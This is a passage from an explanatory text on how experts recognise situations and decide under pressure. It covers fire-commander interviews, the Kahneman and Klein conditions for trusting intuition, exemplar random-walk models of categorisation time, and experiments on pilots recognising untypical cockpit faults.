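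The woman began to roll off the support, so the commander had his men guide her down by the belt. Ladder belts fit over a firefighter's heavy coat, and she was slender, so she slipped through and fell, luckily into the arms of another crew on a ladder below. The commander realised afterwards that he could have tied a rope to her wrists. He had thought about which way she was facing but apparently not about how thin she was. The rescue shows the limits of imagining an action, which tests only the actions that come to mind, and only against the difficulties the person thinks to include.

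### The interviews with fire commanders

Klein and colleagues approached ten fire departments, and seven agreed to take part. They interviewed 26 officers about 32 difficult incidents they had handled: 29 fires, two rescues and a gas leak. The officers had 23 years of experience on average, and none had less than 12. Each officer first told the story from beginning to end. The interviewers then built a timeline with him and went back over it, asking what he had noticed at each point, what else he could have done and why he made the choices he did.

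The researchers defined a *decision point* as a moment when the officer could have acted differently. The officers rarely thought of these moments as choices, and usually they couldn't name an alternative. The interviewers then asked what a foolish novice might have done, or suggested an alternative themselves. A moment counted as a decision point if they could find at least two options.

The researchers found 156 decision points. In 127 of them, or 81%, they judged that the officer had matched the situation to a familiar kind and acted on the match. In three of these, the officer had remembered a particular earlier case. One officer, for example, saw a billboard near the roof of a burning building, remembered another billboard that had fallen, and moved the crowd back. In 18 decisions the officer compared options, and in 11 he faced an unfamiliar situation and had to construct a response.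 By the officers' own estimates, about 78% of the decisions took less than a minute.

One fire, at an oil pumping station, burned for about a week and was unlike anything the local firefighters had dealt with. They matched the situation to a familiar kind at only 10 of 22 decision points, compared with 117 of 134 (87%) in all the other incidents. This is what we would expect if recognition depends on experience. But the firefighters at the pumping station also had more time and usually decided in groups, and either could have led them to compare options more.

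The 81% figure is less reliable than it looks. The interviewers, not the officers, decided which moments were choices, and a moment with only one sensible option is easy to count as recognition. The researchers also read and criticised one another's work, but they had no formal check on whether two people would code the same interview the same way.

It is also debatable whether many of these moments were decisions. The researchers had used the usual definition of a decision, selecting one option from two or more, and few of the officers had consciously done that. *Aviation Decision Making and Situation Awareness Study* (Roth, Klein and Ernst, 2021), a review for the US Army whose second author is a different Klein, defines decision making as forming and refining "a belief or course of action". By that definition, working out where the fire has spread is part of deciding.

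### Studies in other fields

By 1993, Klein could compare the first study with four more. Klein and colleagues' 1993 book gives these shares of decisions made by recognition:

| People studied | Decision points | Made by recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Fire commanders, first study | 156 | 80% |
| Expert fire commanders, second study | 48 | 58% |
| Novice fire commanders, second study | 33 | 46% |
| Commanders at forest fires | 110 | 51% |
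| Cadets leading tank platoons | 55 | 42% |
| Design engineers | 51 | 60% |

The first study gives by far the highest figure, but it included trivial decisions, while the second counted only non-routine command decisions in non-routine incidents. About half is therefore a better estimate than 80% for difficult decisions. Klein's coding rule also worked against his own model, since it counted any sign that a person had contrasted two options as analysis, even if the person soon stopped comparing them. In one of the later studies, two coders agreed on between 87% and 94% of cases, which answers one objection to the first study.

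The table only modestly supports the idea that experts rely on recognition more than novices do. In the second fire study, experts made 58% of their decisions by recognition (about 28 of 48) and novices made 46% (about 15 of 33). With so few decisions, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. The tank cadets, who were in their first ten days of training, had the lowest share, but their task was also different. The engineers were under no time pressure and still made 60% of their difficult decisions by recognition, so people do not use it only when they are in a hurry.

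At the forest fires, commanders used recognition for 56% of decisions about fighting the fire but only 39% of decisions about the organisation, such as whether to relieve someone of command. Klein reports that people compare options more when they have to justify a choice, when different groups disagree about it, or when the information comes as numbers and text rather than as things they can see directly.

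The US Navy became interested in this kind of research after the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacker and shot it down in 1988. The Navy then set up a research programme on decisions under stress. The crew had misjudged what kind of aircraft they faced, and a better method of comparing weapons or tactics would not have corrected that error. Kahneman and Klein (2009) report in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that researchers have since replicated the model in military command and control and in the management of offshore oil installations.

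There is also some laboratory evidence, which doesn't rely on anyone's memory of an emergency. In 1995 Klein and three colleagues found that the first moves chess players thought of were much better than chance. This supports the claim that experienced people can reasonably start with the first option that occurs to them, but it doesn't show that the players found their moves by recognising a kind of position.

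### What the interviews leave open

Most of the evidence consists of people's accounts of what they were thinking weeks, months or years earlier. Klein and MacGregor (1988) explain in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* that emergencies can't be scheduled, and that a commander is unlikely to agree to think aloud for a psychologist during one. They ask about unusual incidents because experts do routine work so automatically that they can say little about it. But they also warn that vivid events come to mind more easily, which affects which events experts choose to describe. Details also change in retelling. In the 1988 account of the laundry-chute fire, the commander sent a hose to the second floor and later found that the fire had passed the third. In the 1993 account, he sent crews to the first and second floors, and the fire had just passed the second.

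At least the interviewers probably didn't suggest the idea of recognition to the officers. They had expected officers to compare two options, and they asked first about rules, calculation and deliberation. They turned to other explanations only when an officer reported none of these.

A more serious worry is that people may compare things without being aware of it. Klein accepts that he can't rule this out, but he puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks it happens. That seems fair for a slow comparison of costs and benefits, which would be hard to fit into thirty seconds. It is less convincing for a comparison of kinds of situation, because the exemplar model doesn't require people to notice the calculations it describes. The result might feel to them exactly like simple recognition.

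The coding of decisions also concerned actions, so a commander who was torn between two readings of a fire but thought of only one thing to do would still have counted as not comparing options. The interviews are therefore fairly good evidence that experienced people often act without consciously comparing actions, but weaker evidence that they first settle on a single kind of situation. For example, the man who ordered his crew out of the hot, quiet house had not settled on one.

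The interviews also don't show that recognition leads to good decisions. Klein and colleagues say they were studying how officers decided, not whether they were right, and they found some errors of judgement. Researchers have been able to check more in other fields. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a unit for newborn babies who could detect dangerous infections before the blood tests came back positive, but couldn't at first explain how. Interviews about particular babies produced a list of cues. Some were absent from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the list, and it became part of a training programme.

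### When recognition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman is known for showing how often intuitive judgement goes wrong, while Klein spent much of his career studying cases where it goes right. They wrote their 2009 article to find out where they disagreed, but they agreed on most points. Both accept Simon's view that skilled intuition is simply recognition. A cue in the situation gives the expert access to information in memory, and that information supplies the answer.

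They agree that such an intuition deserves trust only if the environment is regular enough to provide valid cues and the person has had an adequate opportunity to learn them, through practice and good feedback. Burning buildings probably meet the first condition, since there are likely to be early signs that one is about to collapse. Share prices do not, because if public information could predict them, they would already reflect that information. A regular environment can still involve luck, as in poker, where players get better at identifying good bets but still lose some of them.

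Fire commanders also get quick feedback on some of their judgements. One of them told Klein and colleagues that if water is reaching the seat of a fire, the smoke should start to turn white within 30 to 60 seconds. Commanders get much less feedback on the options they never try. The commander at the overpass discovered the problem with ladder belts only because the woman fell out of one.

Feedback can even teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he spread the disease himself and his hunches appeared to be right.

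A person can't tell by introspection whether the two conditions hold, because intuitions that come from skill feel the same as those that come from a crude rule of thumb. People's confidence also depends more on whether the evidence is consistent than on how good it is. Experts are also good at some parts of their job and bad at others. An auditor may judge accounts receivable well and signs of fraud badly. A veteran firefighter may lack the experience to judge a fire in a skyscraper where something has damaged the heat shielding on the steel.

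Kahneman and Klein still had different hunches about how often professional intuitions are unskilled. Their traditions also measure skill differently. Klein's colleagues compare a professional with the best people in the same field, often by asking his peers. Kahneman's compare him with the best prediction that a formula can make from the same information, which is a harder test. In one study from that tradition, 29 clinicians judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The researcher fitted a simple statistical model to each clinician's judgements, and on new cases the models almost always did better than the clinicians they imitated, probably because the clinicians were less consistent. Researchers on Kahneman's side therefore tend to recommend replacing judgement with a formula wherever possible, while those on Klein's side doubt that formulas work in complicated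 situations. The two men describe their sharpest differences as emotional. Kahneman enjoys seeing overconfident experts exposed, while Klein enjoys hearing about bureaucratic procedures that fail.

The woman at the window fails at least the second condition, so if she feels sure that the man is a thief, her feeling is poor evidence. The same feeling would be much better evidence from a locksmith who checks each customer's papers.

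### Choosing by remembered results

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed *case-based decision theory* in 1995. It connects situations with actions through experience, as Klein's model does, but it does without kinds of situation altogether. A person remembers cases, each made up of a problem q, an act a and a result r. Faced with a new problem p, she gives each act the value

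U(a) = Σ s(p, q) × u(r)

and chooses the act with the highest value. The sum runs over the remembered cases in which someone took act a, s(p, q) is how similar the old problem is to the new one, and u(r) is how good or bad the result was. An act with no history scores 0, which serves as the level of a result that is just acceptable.

Suppose the woman remembers three cases, with invented numbers:

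| What she did | How it turned out | Similarity to tonight | Value of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rang the police | They caught a thief | 0.5 | 6 |
| Rang the police | The man owned the car | 0.8 | −3 |
| Went down to help | A grateful neighbour | 0.6 | 4 |

Ringing the police scores 0.5 × 6 − 0.8 × 3 = 0.6, and going down scores 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, so she goes down. She decides without judging whether the man is a thief. She doesn't call out a question from the window, because she has never tried that and it scores 0. She would choose it only if every act she had tried scored below 0. In this respect the theory describes a satisficer, who keeps doing what has worked acceptably and tries something new when it stops working.

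The formula adds up results, so it also favours actions a person has taken often. If she had rung the police ten times, each time with a similarity of 0.5 and a mildly good result of 1, ringing would score 5 and beat the single visit that went very well. Gilboa and Schmeidler also have a version that uses a weighted average, which removes this effect.

The fire study is not decisive evidence against the theory, because the economists' formula, like the exemplar model, doesn't require anyone to recall a case consciously. Klein expected officers to draw on particular past fires and asked about them specifically, but he found only three instances. Klein and colleagues (1993) suggest that after hundreds of fires the separate cases had merged. The overpass case is harder for the theory to explain. The commander rejected the harness because he imagined a bad result, when he had no memory of one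 in that position. One could add imagined cases to the memory, but the choice would then depend mostly on imagination, which the formula doesn't explain. The theory also leaves out expectancies. It can explain why the woman would go down and help, but not what she would expect to see when she gets there.

### Acting without settling the kind

The other alternative keeps the kinds but never chooses between them. Suppose now that the woman can only ring the police or do nothing. A needless call costs 1 and an unreported theft costs 4. If p is the probability of theft, ringing has an expected cost of 1 − p and doing nothing has an expected cost of 4p. Ringing is better when

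1 − p < 4p, or p > 1/5

So she should ring whenever theft is more than 20% likely. For the man who answers calmly, the models of categorisation gave probabilities of theft from 28% to 79%, all above that threshold. She can therefore decide to ring without settling what kind of situation this is or knowing which theory of categorisation is true.

If she first decided which kind of situation was more likely and then acted on that alone, she would sometimes do worse. At a probability of 0.3 that he was not the owner, she would decide that he was and do nothing, with an expected loss of 1.2, when ringing would have had an expected loss of 0.7. The two methods lead to different actions only when the probability is between 0.2 and 0.5. Below that range she would do nothing under either method, and above it she would ring.

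The difference can be very large when the stakes are less even. Klein and colleagues (1993) discuss the Libyan airliner that Israeli forces brought down in 1973. The Israeli general in charge was willing to believe it was a commercial flight off course until it seemed to prepare to land and then fled west. He tried to imagine why a legitimate pilot would do that, couldn't, and concluded that the flight was not legitimate. That made the goal and the action obvious, and he had the plane forced down. It really was a lost airliner, and more than a hundred people died. Klein writes that even in retrospect it is hard to specify a better strategy, but weighing the probabilities looks like one. If killing a planeload of passengers is 50 times as bad as letting a hostile aircraft escape, forcing the plane down makes sense only if the chance that it is hostile is above 50/51, or about 98%. Failing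 to think of an innocent explanation is some evidence of hostility, but hardly enough to make it 98% likely.

Committing to one kind can still be the better policy, partly because it saves time. In the car example, settling on the more likely kind loses at most 1.5 on average, and the loss comes near that only when the probability is just under one half. If the delay from weighing the probabilities would lose her more than 1.5, she does better to commit. Fires grow fast, and an experienced commander's first reading is often right, so committing may be better for him most of the time.

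Another reason is that some responses don't work together. At a chemical plant, one of the commanders in the 1985 study needed water to cool storage tanks and foam to smother a fire. Using both at once would have diluted the foam and made it useless, so he cooled the tanks first and then switched to foam. He knew what he was facing, but someone unsure which of two kinds of fire they faced would have the same problem, because a bit of each treatment could be worse than either alone. Crews also need one plan, because splitting their effort between searching the building and attacking the fire may leave both unfinished.

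A definite reading of the situation is also easier to check. A commander who has decided that his hoses are reaching the seat of the fire knows to look for white smoke within a minute, and what it means if he doesn't see any. Someone who kept several possibilities in mind could do this too, but he would have to remember what to expect under each one.

A person can decide to act without deciding what the situation is. The woman can ring the police because theft is likely enough, and report only what she has seen, which is that a man is forcing a car door, without claiming that he is stealing the car.

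## Why untypical events take longer to recognise

The woman at the window can ring the police before she knows what she is watching, but an airline crew usually has to recognise a fault before they can look up what to do about it. This is because, as Clewley and Nixon point out, manufacturers and airlines arrange their emergency checklists by kind of fault. Some faults take much longer to recognise than others, and a fault may get worse in the meantime.

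Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people recognise typical members of a category more quickly than untypical ones. People take less time to confirm that a robin is a bird than that a penguin is. They also learn typical members more easily and tend to name them first when asked for examples. These differences are called the *typicality effect*. The similarity formulas described earlier can't explain the difference in speed, because they give only a probability for each kind and don't predict how long recognition takes.

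### A race between memories

In 1997 Robert Nosofsky and a colleague extended the exemplar model to predict how long a judgement takes. In *An Exemplar-Based Random Walk Model of Perceptual Categorization*, Palmeri describes the extended model as combining Nosofsky's similarity formula with Gordon Logan's theory of how skills become automatic, in which memories of past occasions race to be retrieved.

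In the random-walk model, seeing the man at the car door starts a race among the woman's six memories. Memories that more closely resemble the scene tend to finish sooner, but the finishing times are partly random. The winner moves a counter up by one if it is a memory of a theft and down by one if it is a memory of a lockout. The races repeat until the counter reaches +3, when she concludes that she is seeing a theft, or −3, when she concludes that it is a lockout. These thresholds represent how much evidence she wants before deciding.

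In the random walk, the scene reminds her of one case at a time until one kind is three reminders ahead of the other. This falls between weighing all six memories at once and relying on the first that comes to mind, which is what she would do with thresholds of +1 and −1.

Three formulas give the average time:

p = T ÷ (T + L)

mean time per step = a + 1/(T + L)

mean number of steps = A/(p − q) × (1 − (q/p)ᴬ) ÷ (1 + (q/p)ᴬ)

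T is the scene's total similarity to the remembered thefts, and L is its total similarity to the remembered lockouts. The chance that the next reminder is a theft, p, is the ratio the exemplar model gives as the probability of theft, and q is 1 − p. A is the threshold, here 3. The constant a is the time she needs on each step to register which kind of case she has remembered. The rest of the step is the time the winning memory takes to finish the race, which shortens as total similarity rises because more or closer memories are in the race. The third formula is a standard result for random walks with equal thresholds.

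With a set at 1, the invented car-door cases come out like this, in arbitrary units of time:

| Case | Chance that a reminder is a theft | Mean steps | Mean time per step | Mean total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical theft (1110) | 0.93 | 3.5 | 1.58 | 5.5 |
| The same, but he answers calmly (1111) | 0.54 | 8.9 | 2.11 | 18.8 |
| Typical theft, in a wetsuit | 0.93 | 3.5 | 2.93 | 10.3 |
| Calm answer, in a wetsuit | 0.54 | 8.9 | 4.72 | 41.9 |

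In the typical case, the first three reminders are all thefts about 80% of the time, so the counter usually goes straight to +3. When the man answers calmly, thefts and lockouts come to mind almost equally often, so the counter moves up and down. She takes more than three times as long to decide, and she concludes that it is a theft only 60% of the time.

None of her remembered cases includes a wetsuit. This mismatch multiplies their similarity to the present case by 0.3, for thefts and lockouts alike, so p and the verdict don't change. But every memory takes longer to retrieve, and the typical case now takes 10.3 units instead of 5.5. Strangeness makes each step of the walk longer and ambiguity adds steps, so the two effects multiply when a case is both strange and ambiguous. The calm answer takes her about 13 extra units when the man is in ordinary clothes and about 32 when he is in a wetsuit.

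### Noise, experience and caution

*Effects of similarity and practice on speeded classification response times and accuracies* (Nosofsky and Alfonso-Reese, 1999) uses a fuller version of the model. It adds background noise, meaning elements in memory that are unrelated to the scene but sometimes win the race and push the counter in a random direction. In the formulas, this adds a number b to both T and L. With this noise, a strange feature also makes the reminders less consistent. If b is 0.1, the wetsuit lowers p from 0.88 to 0.81, which raises the mean number of steps from 3.9 to 4.7. The total time rises from 5.9 to 11.3.

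If a scene resembled nothing she remembered, only noise would move the counter. It would drift for about 54 units on average and then stop at theft or lockout by chance. In this form, the model can't end with her having no idea what she is seeing, although failure to categorise is fairly common in real emergencies. To allow for this, the model would need a time limit or a rule for giving up when reminders come too slowly.

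The fuller version also gives each memory a strength, which may depend on how recent it is and how long the person studied the case. A pilot's memory of a fault practised once, years ago, would be at a disadvantage in the race even if it matched the present fault exactly.

Experience helps by adding memories. Suppose a locksmith remembers ten times as many cases as the woman, in the same proportions. Without the noise, his time for the typical theft falls to 3.7, and his time for the calm man falls from 18.8 to 9.9. He still needs an average of 8.9 steps for the calm man, because extra memories in the same proportions don't make the reminders more consistent. To cut the number of steps, he would have to notice cues that the woman misses, such as whether the man handles the tool like someone who has used one before.

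Caution slows decisions more when the case is ambiguous. If the woman doubles her thresholds to +6 and −6, she takes twice as long to decide about the typical theft, 11.1 units, and almost four times as long to decide about the calm man, 72 units. Her chance of deciding that the calm man is stealing rises only from 60% to 70%.

### Testing the model on shades of red

To test the model, Nosofsky and Alfonso-Reese had students sort 12 shades of red, which differed in brightness and saturation, into two categories the researchers had defined. Each student saw every shade 32 times, had to answer as quickly as possible without making errors, and learned the right answer after each response. Afterwards the students rated how similar each pair of shades looked, and the researchers used the ratings to calculate the distances between shades.

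Students sorted the easiest shade in 0.58 seconds on average, with 99% accuracy, and the hardest in 1.12 seconds, with 67% accuracy. They were generally quicker with shades further from the boundary, which is where a shade's total similarity to each category is equal. The model, which had eight adjustable numbers fitted to 96 measurements, accounted for 93.9% of the variation in average times and 96.4% of the variation in accuracy. The best-fitting thresholds were 3.2 and 2.8, so the 3 in the car-door example is at least a reasonable choice.

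These figures are averages for 76 students. The researchers left out about two thirds of the 145 students who took part for course credit, because many had failed to learn the categories. The weakest students, analysed separately, found the same shades hard and easy, but the gap was smaller, at 0.99 seconds for the hardest and 0.68 for the easiest.

The model wrongly predicted that students would get faster throughout the session. In the first half, they hardly sped up at all on the two hardest shades. Nosofsky and his colleague suspect that the students realised they kept getting these shades wrong and took more care over them, which in the model means raising the thresholds. The version they tested cannot raise them for some shades and not others.

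Early in the session, wrong answers took longer than right ones for 10 of the 12 shades. With equal thresholds, the simple model predicts the same average time for both. Nosofsky and his colleague attribute the difference to variation between people and between moments, such as lapses of attention or forgetting. A person with inconsistent reminders is slower and more likely to be wrong. If this carries over to emergencies, people who take longer than usual to name a problem should trust the name less.

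The experiment tested ambiguity and practice much more directly than strangeness, since the students saw all 12 shades repeatedly. It also can't establish that people use exemplars. If the counter in the car-door example responded only to the man's similarity to two prototypes, with the same thresholds, the typical theft would take 6.2 units and the calm man 18.8, which is almost the same pattern. In other proposed models, people make a separate decision about each feature and then combine the decisions with a logical rule. Most theories therefore predict slower recognition of untypical cases, and the useful question for practice is how large the effect is outside the laboratory.

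### What pilots regard as typical

To study the typicality effect in the cockpit, researchers first need to know which faults pilots consider typical. Clewley and Nixon (2020), in *Penguins, Birds, and Pilot Knowledge*, gave written scenarios to 118 pilots from two bases of one European short-haul airline, all flying the same type of aircraft. Of these pilots, 48 rated how typical fuel system problems were, and the other 70 did the same for *unstable approaches*, in which an aircraft comes in to land outside the limits for speed, rate of descent or engine thrust. Both groups used the usual scale from 1 to 9.

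| Scenario | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Fuel: tanks slightly out of balance | 6.47 |
| Fuel: less than planned will remain on arrival | 4.52 |
| Fuel: leak | 1.85 |
| Approach: speed too high | 5.76 |
| Approach: descending too fast | 4.91 |
| Approach: engines at idle | 4.74 |

The fuel imbalance and the fuel leak have very different ratings. This could matter in flight because a leak on one side drains one tank faster than the other, so its early signs may look like an imbalance. In the random-walk model, those signs would keep bringing imbalances to mind. The ratings of the approaches differ much less. Pilots rated excessive speed about one point above the other two, which did not differ from each other by a statistically reliable amount.

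Clewley and Nixon also asked the 70 pilots where they had got most of their knowledge of each kind of event:

| Main source | Fuel events | Unstable approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Flight simulator | 46% | 18% |
| Everyday flying | 6% | 59% |
| Manuals and checklists | 23% | 10% |
| Classroom | 25% | 13% |

Each source has a weakness. Aircraft fuel systems are reliable, so a pilot may know a serious fuel fault only from a few simplified exercises. Everyday flying includes many approaches, but most go normally, so a pilot forms a strong prototype of a good approach and sees few examples of how one can go wrong. These are the researchers' interpretations, which the survey didn't test. The survey asked for a single main source, and people don't always remember correctly where they learned something.

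Clewley and Nixon use the crash of an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 at San Francisco in July 2013 as an example. The crew were landing by eye in good weather, without some of the usual landing aids and automation. Just over five miles from touchdown they were 450 feet too high. They put the engines at idle and descended steeply. The aircraft crossed the correct descent path at about 400 feet, but it was sinking fast and losing speed. Then, 2.5 seconds before impact, one of the pilots called for them to abandon the landing. The aircraft hit the sea wall in front of the runway, and three passengers died. The pilots had more than 26,000 flying hours between them. The case fits the idea that they failed to recognise an unusual combination of conditions, though an accident report can't show that typicality was the cause.

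### Choosing a response to an untypical fault

The two researchers next tested whether pilots do worse with untypical faults. They recruited 56 pilots, again from a single short-haul airline, and randomly split them into two groups of 28. Each pilot saw a list of eight items on a screen and had 60 seconds to move every item to the most appropriate of three responses. Four of the items were the same for everyone and didn't count towards the accuracy score. For the control group, the researchers drew the other four at random from the 169 faults in the aircraft's emergency checklist. For the second group, they drew four at random from the 72 faults in the sections on flight controls and on instruments and autopilot, and a senior captain confirmed that each was untypical.

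Pilots given untypical faults chose the right response for 76.8% of their faults, compared with 96.4% in the control group. They took 45.3 seconds on average to finish the whole list, while the control group took 35.2. If both groups spent equally long on the four shared items, each untypical fault took about 2.5 seconds longer. That delay would rarely matter in the air. The wrong responses are more worrying, because they could lead a crew to work through the wrong checklist.

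All 56 pilots later rated both sets of faults for typicality. The random faults, used as controls, averaged 4.5, slightly below the middle of the scale, and the untypical ones averaged 2.1. A comparison with highly typical faults might have shown a larger difference in speed, though accuracy had little room to improve.

The researchers assigned pilots to the two groups at random, so differences between the pilots are unlikely to explain the results. Differences between the two sets of faults could, because every pilot in a group saw the same four faults, and the rudder and spoiler faults seem to have caused most of the trouble. With a different set of faults, the gap could have been considerably larger or smaller.

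In the task, the screen named each fault, so the pilots did not have to recognise it from cues. They only had to know which response went with that kind of fault. The experiment is good evidence that this knowledge is weaker for unusual faults, but only indirect evidence about recognition.

### Warnings that come and go

In another experiment, the researchers tested recognition more directly. 65 pilots watched a short animation of a cockpit display and then had 15 seconds to pick what they had seen from six options. The typical warning, "DEICE PRESS", means that pressure in the de-icing system is low. Pilots of this aircraft see it regularly, and they gave it a typicality rating of 6.2. The untypical warning, "ATT 1", appears after a failure in the system that measures the aircraft's attitude and heading, and they rated it 2.3.

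Each warning appeared in two versions. The steady version stayed on for two seconds. The intermittent version appeared for one second, gave way to normal indications, and then appeared for another second. This mildly imitated the unstable indications on AF447. Every pilot saw all four combinations in random order.

| Share of pilots who identified the warning | Steady | Intermittent |
|---|---|---|
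| Typical warning | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Untypical warning | 64.6% | 41.5% |

All but one of the 65 pilots identified the typical warning, whether it was steady or intermittent. For the untypical warning, 23 pilots failed to identify it when it was steady and 38 when it was intermittent. Average times ranged from 7.0 seconds for the steady typical warning to 11.3 seconds for the intermittent untypical one. Making the warning intermittent delayed pilots more when it was untypical.

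For each warning, the six options included the correct answer and two others from the same section of the checklist. A pilot who recognised only which system was affected could have been right a third of the time by guessing among those three. The pilots as a group were right 41.5% of the time, which is only a little better.

The pattern resembles the car-door numbers, in which a calm answer takes longer when the man is also wearing a wetsuit. The normal indications between the two flashes may bring to mind cases in which nothing was wrong, and so add conflicting steps to a walk that was already slow. This is speculation, because the scene in the model stays the same while the counter moves, and nobody fitted the model to the pilots' answers.

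The experiment used only two warnings, and they differ in wording as well as typicality. "DEICE PRESS" nearly describes the fault in plain words, while "ATT 1" is an abbreviation and a number. A passenger with no training could probably remember "DEICE PRESS" more easily after a two-second glimpse. Some of the difference may therefore come from the wording, and finding out how much would require several warnings of each kind, with similarly clear labels. The wording is a less obvious explanation for the effect of the interruption, since the label "ATT 1" was the same in both versions. Still, an abbreviation that is hard to take in during one steady look may be even harder to take in during two short ones.

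### Friendly, alarm and hostile events

Clewley and Nixon sort flight safety events into three levels according to how well they match what the crew already know:

| Level | Match with known kinds | Predicted response |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly | Clear, stable cues close to a prototype or a well-remembered case | The crew recognise the event and follow the procedure |
| Alarm | A limited match, often with conflicting, intermittent or oddly combined cues | Recognition may be late or wrong, and the crew may misuse the procedure |
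| Hostile | Little or no match with anything the crew know | Recognition may be late, wrong or absent, and the procedure may fail altogether |

Their friendly example is the crew mentioned earlier who shut down a damaged engine. They had just taken off from Orlando, Florida, in January 2013 when their Airbus A330 hit a bird at 530 feet. A display showed that engine 1 had failed and that its oil pressure was low, and the engine's other readings were fluctuating. The cues were all consistent with each other. Engines rarely fail on take-off, but crews practise for it often, so the situation closely matched their training. They returned to Orlando and landed safely.

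The crew of a Boeing 757 were about 1,250 feet above the ground when they were told to go around, or abandon the landing and climb away. The captain switched off the automatic thrust control and applied full power, but he left the autopilot on, and it continued to follow the path down to the runway. The aircraft accelerated quickly. He then disconnected the autopilot and climbed by hand, but the aircraft deviated from its cleared altitude and exceeded the speed limits for two wing flap settings, by 18 and 47 knots.

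Pilots usually practise go-arounds in a simulator with one engine out, from about 200 feet, when bad weather has already led them to expect to abandon the landing. The captain said that in training "you know they [go-arounds] are coming". This go-around began much higher, with both engines working, and came as a surprise.

The crew's next problem was even less familiar. Two warnings appeared, one for the slats at the front of the wing and one for the flaps at the back, partly because of the excessive speed and partly because the crew had done a checklist incorrectly. The warnings had similar names, and they disappeared when the crew switched to the alternate flap control. Crews don't practise flying too fast with the flaps out, because it normally happens only by mistake, so these pilots had no earlier case to compare it with. They weren't sure they had exceeded the limits. They also mishandled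 the flap procedure, but landed safely.

The second half of this incident supports the framework better than the first. The captain didn't have to recognise the go-around, because someone had told him to fly one. His first mistake was leaving out a step, which he could have done even if he had categorised the situation correctly. Clewley and Nixon would reply that he had learned the steps as part of a typical go-around and lost track of them when the circumstances changed. That is plausible, but it extends the theory from recognising a situation to carrying out a familiar task in unfamiliar conditions.

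The framework's example of a hostile event is AF447. Cues at the alarm and hostile levels can be equally confusing, and the levels differ mainly in how much relevant knowledge the crew have. An event is therefore hostile only in relation to a particular crew, and the same fault might only reach the alarm level for pilots who had recently practised a version of it. This makes the framework more realistic but harder to test. In a fair test, raters who knew each crew's training but not the outcome would assign many incidents to the three levels, and researchers would then compare those levels with what the crews did.

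### Typical, familiar or expected

None of the pilot experiments separates typicality from familiarity. The researchers chose the untypical faults for the 56 pilots partly because crews rarely meet them, and "DEICE PRESS" was typical largely because pilots see it so often. The results might look much the same if pilots were slower with anything they had seldom seen. Rarity and untypicality usually go together, which is one reason the studies are still useful to an airline that wants to know where its pilots are likely to struggle.

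In the random-walk model, a fault that resembles other kinds of fault takes more steps to recognise, whereas one that the pilot has rarely met takes longer on each step. If pilots have met a fault too seldom, more practice with it would help. If it looks like something else, they would do better to practise telling the two apart. Clewley and Nixon propose exercises that might provide some of both kinds of practice. For example, pilots would first deal with a clear case of mismatched airspeed readings, and then with one in which the readings come and go.

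Pilots can respond badly even to an event they know is coming if it happens at an unexpected moment. PsyPost (2018) reports a simulator study in which Landman and her colleagues told pilots that their aircraft would stall three minutes after it passed a landmark. For some pilots it did, but for others it stalled about five seconds before the landmark, while the researchers were distracting them by asking how sick they felt. The surprised pilots followed the recovery procedure less closely. The distraction may account for part of this, but all the pilots knew what kind of event to expect and had been told to carry out the recovery. The pilots in the online experiments were at a screen, waiting for a question about a fault. A pilot whose flight has been uneventful for hours has no such warning, so pilots in flight may well take longer and make more errors than those experiments suggest.

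## Unexpected actors and ambiguous emergencies

A pilot who recognises a failed sensor only has to predict how a machine will behave. But in many emergencies the danger comes from a person, and what happens next depends on what that person wants. The woman at the window, for example, has to work out what the man at the car door wants.

### What a role tells an observer

Each role in an event schema brings expectations about what the person in it wants. A car thief wants to drive off without attracting attention, while an owner who has locked himself out may welcome it. Radvansky and Zacks note that observers often want to know about people's moods, goals and relations to others present. The woman can't see any of these, but she can infer them once she has given the man a role.

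A visible sign of someone's role can therefore outweigh everything else in the scene. Suppose, with invented figures, that a man in a breakdown-service jacket appears in one in four lockouts but only one in 200 thefts. In the town where 40% of forced doors are thefts, the jacket lowers the probability of theft from 0.40 to about 0.01. But a thief who realises this can buy a jacket. If a jacket appeared in one in ten thefts, the probability would be 0.21, just above the level at which ringing the police was worthwhile in the earlier example. The woman couldn't see this difference from her window, so she would go on trusting the jacket until somebody told her about the thefts.

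### How quickly people see who acts on whom

People can pick out the basic roles in a scene very quickly. In 2013 Alon Hafri and two colleagues showed adults pictures of one person acting on another, such as a girl pushing a boy, for 37 or 73 milliseconds. Rissman and Majid report in *Thematic roles* that, when asked whether the boy was performing the action, people did better than chance even at 37 milliseconds.

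Hafri, Trueswell and Strickland (2016), in *Extraction of Event Roles From Visual Scenes is Rapid, Automatic*, tested whether people notice who is doing what to whom even when they have no reason to. Twenty-four people each looked at about 1,600 photographs of a man and a woman. Half pressed a button to show which side the man was on, and half did the same for the woman. The task did not depend on whether that person was, for example, kicking or being kicked. Yet responses, which took 383 milliseconds on average, were 6 milliseconds slower when the person's role had changed since the previous photograph. These participants were also asked occasionally which action they had just seen. When 24 new participants did the task without these questions or any mention of actions, there was still a delay of 3 milliseconds.

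Such a delay doesn't matter in practice, but it suggests that people register who is acting on whom without trying. The photographs were easy, though, because they showed the ten actions whose roles people had agreed on most in the earlier study. Men and women also filled both roles equally often, so the experiments don't show what happens when an unlikely person performs an action. And people extracted only the abstract roles of agent and patient, which are the same in a theft and a lockout.

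### Strangers and spouses

In *Bystander Response to an Assault*, Shotland and Straw (1976) staged the same fight between a man and a woman but varied their apparent relationship. Fifty-one undergraduates witnessed what they took to be a real, violent fight. In one version the woman shouted, "Get away from me; I don't know you." In the other she shouted that she didn't know why she had ever married him. About 65% of the students intervened when the pair seemed to be strangers, but only 19% when they seemed to be married.

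One explanation is that the students thought a married couple's fight was none of their business. Shotland and Straw showed films of the fight to another 224 students. Although the fights were identical, viewers thought the woman was being hurt more, and was more likely to want help, when the man was a stranger. So the relationship affected what they thought was happening as well as what they thought they should do about it. Viewers also expected a stranger to run away and a husband to stay and fight, so some of the students who held back may have recognised a serious assault and been afraid of the husband.

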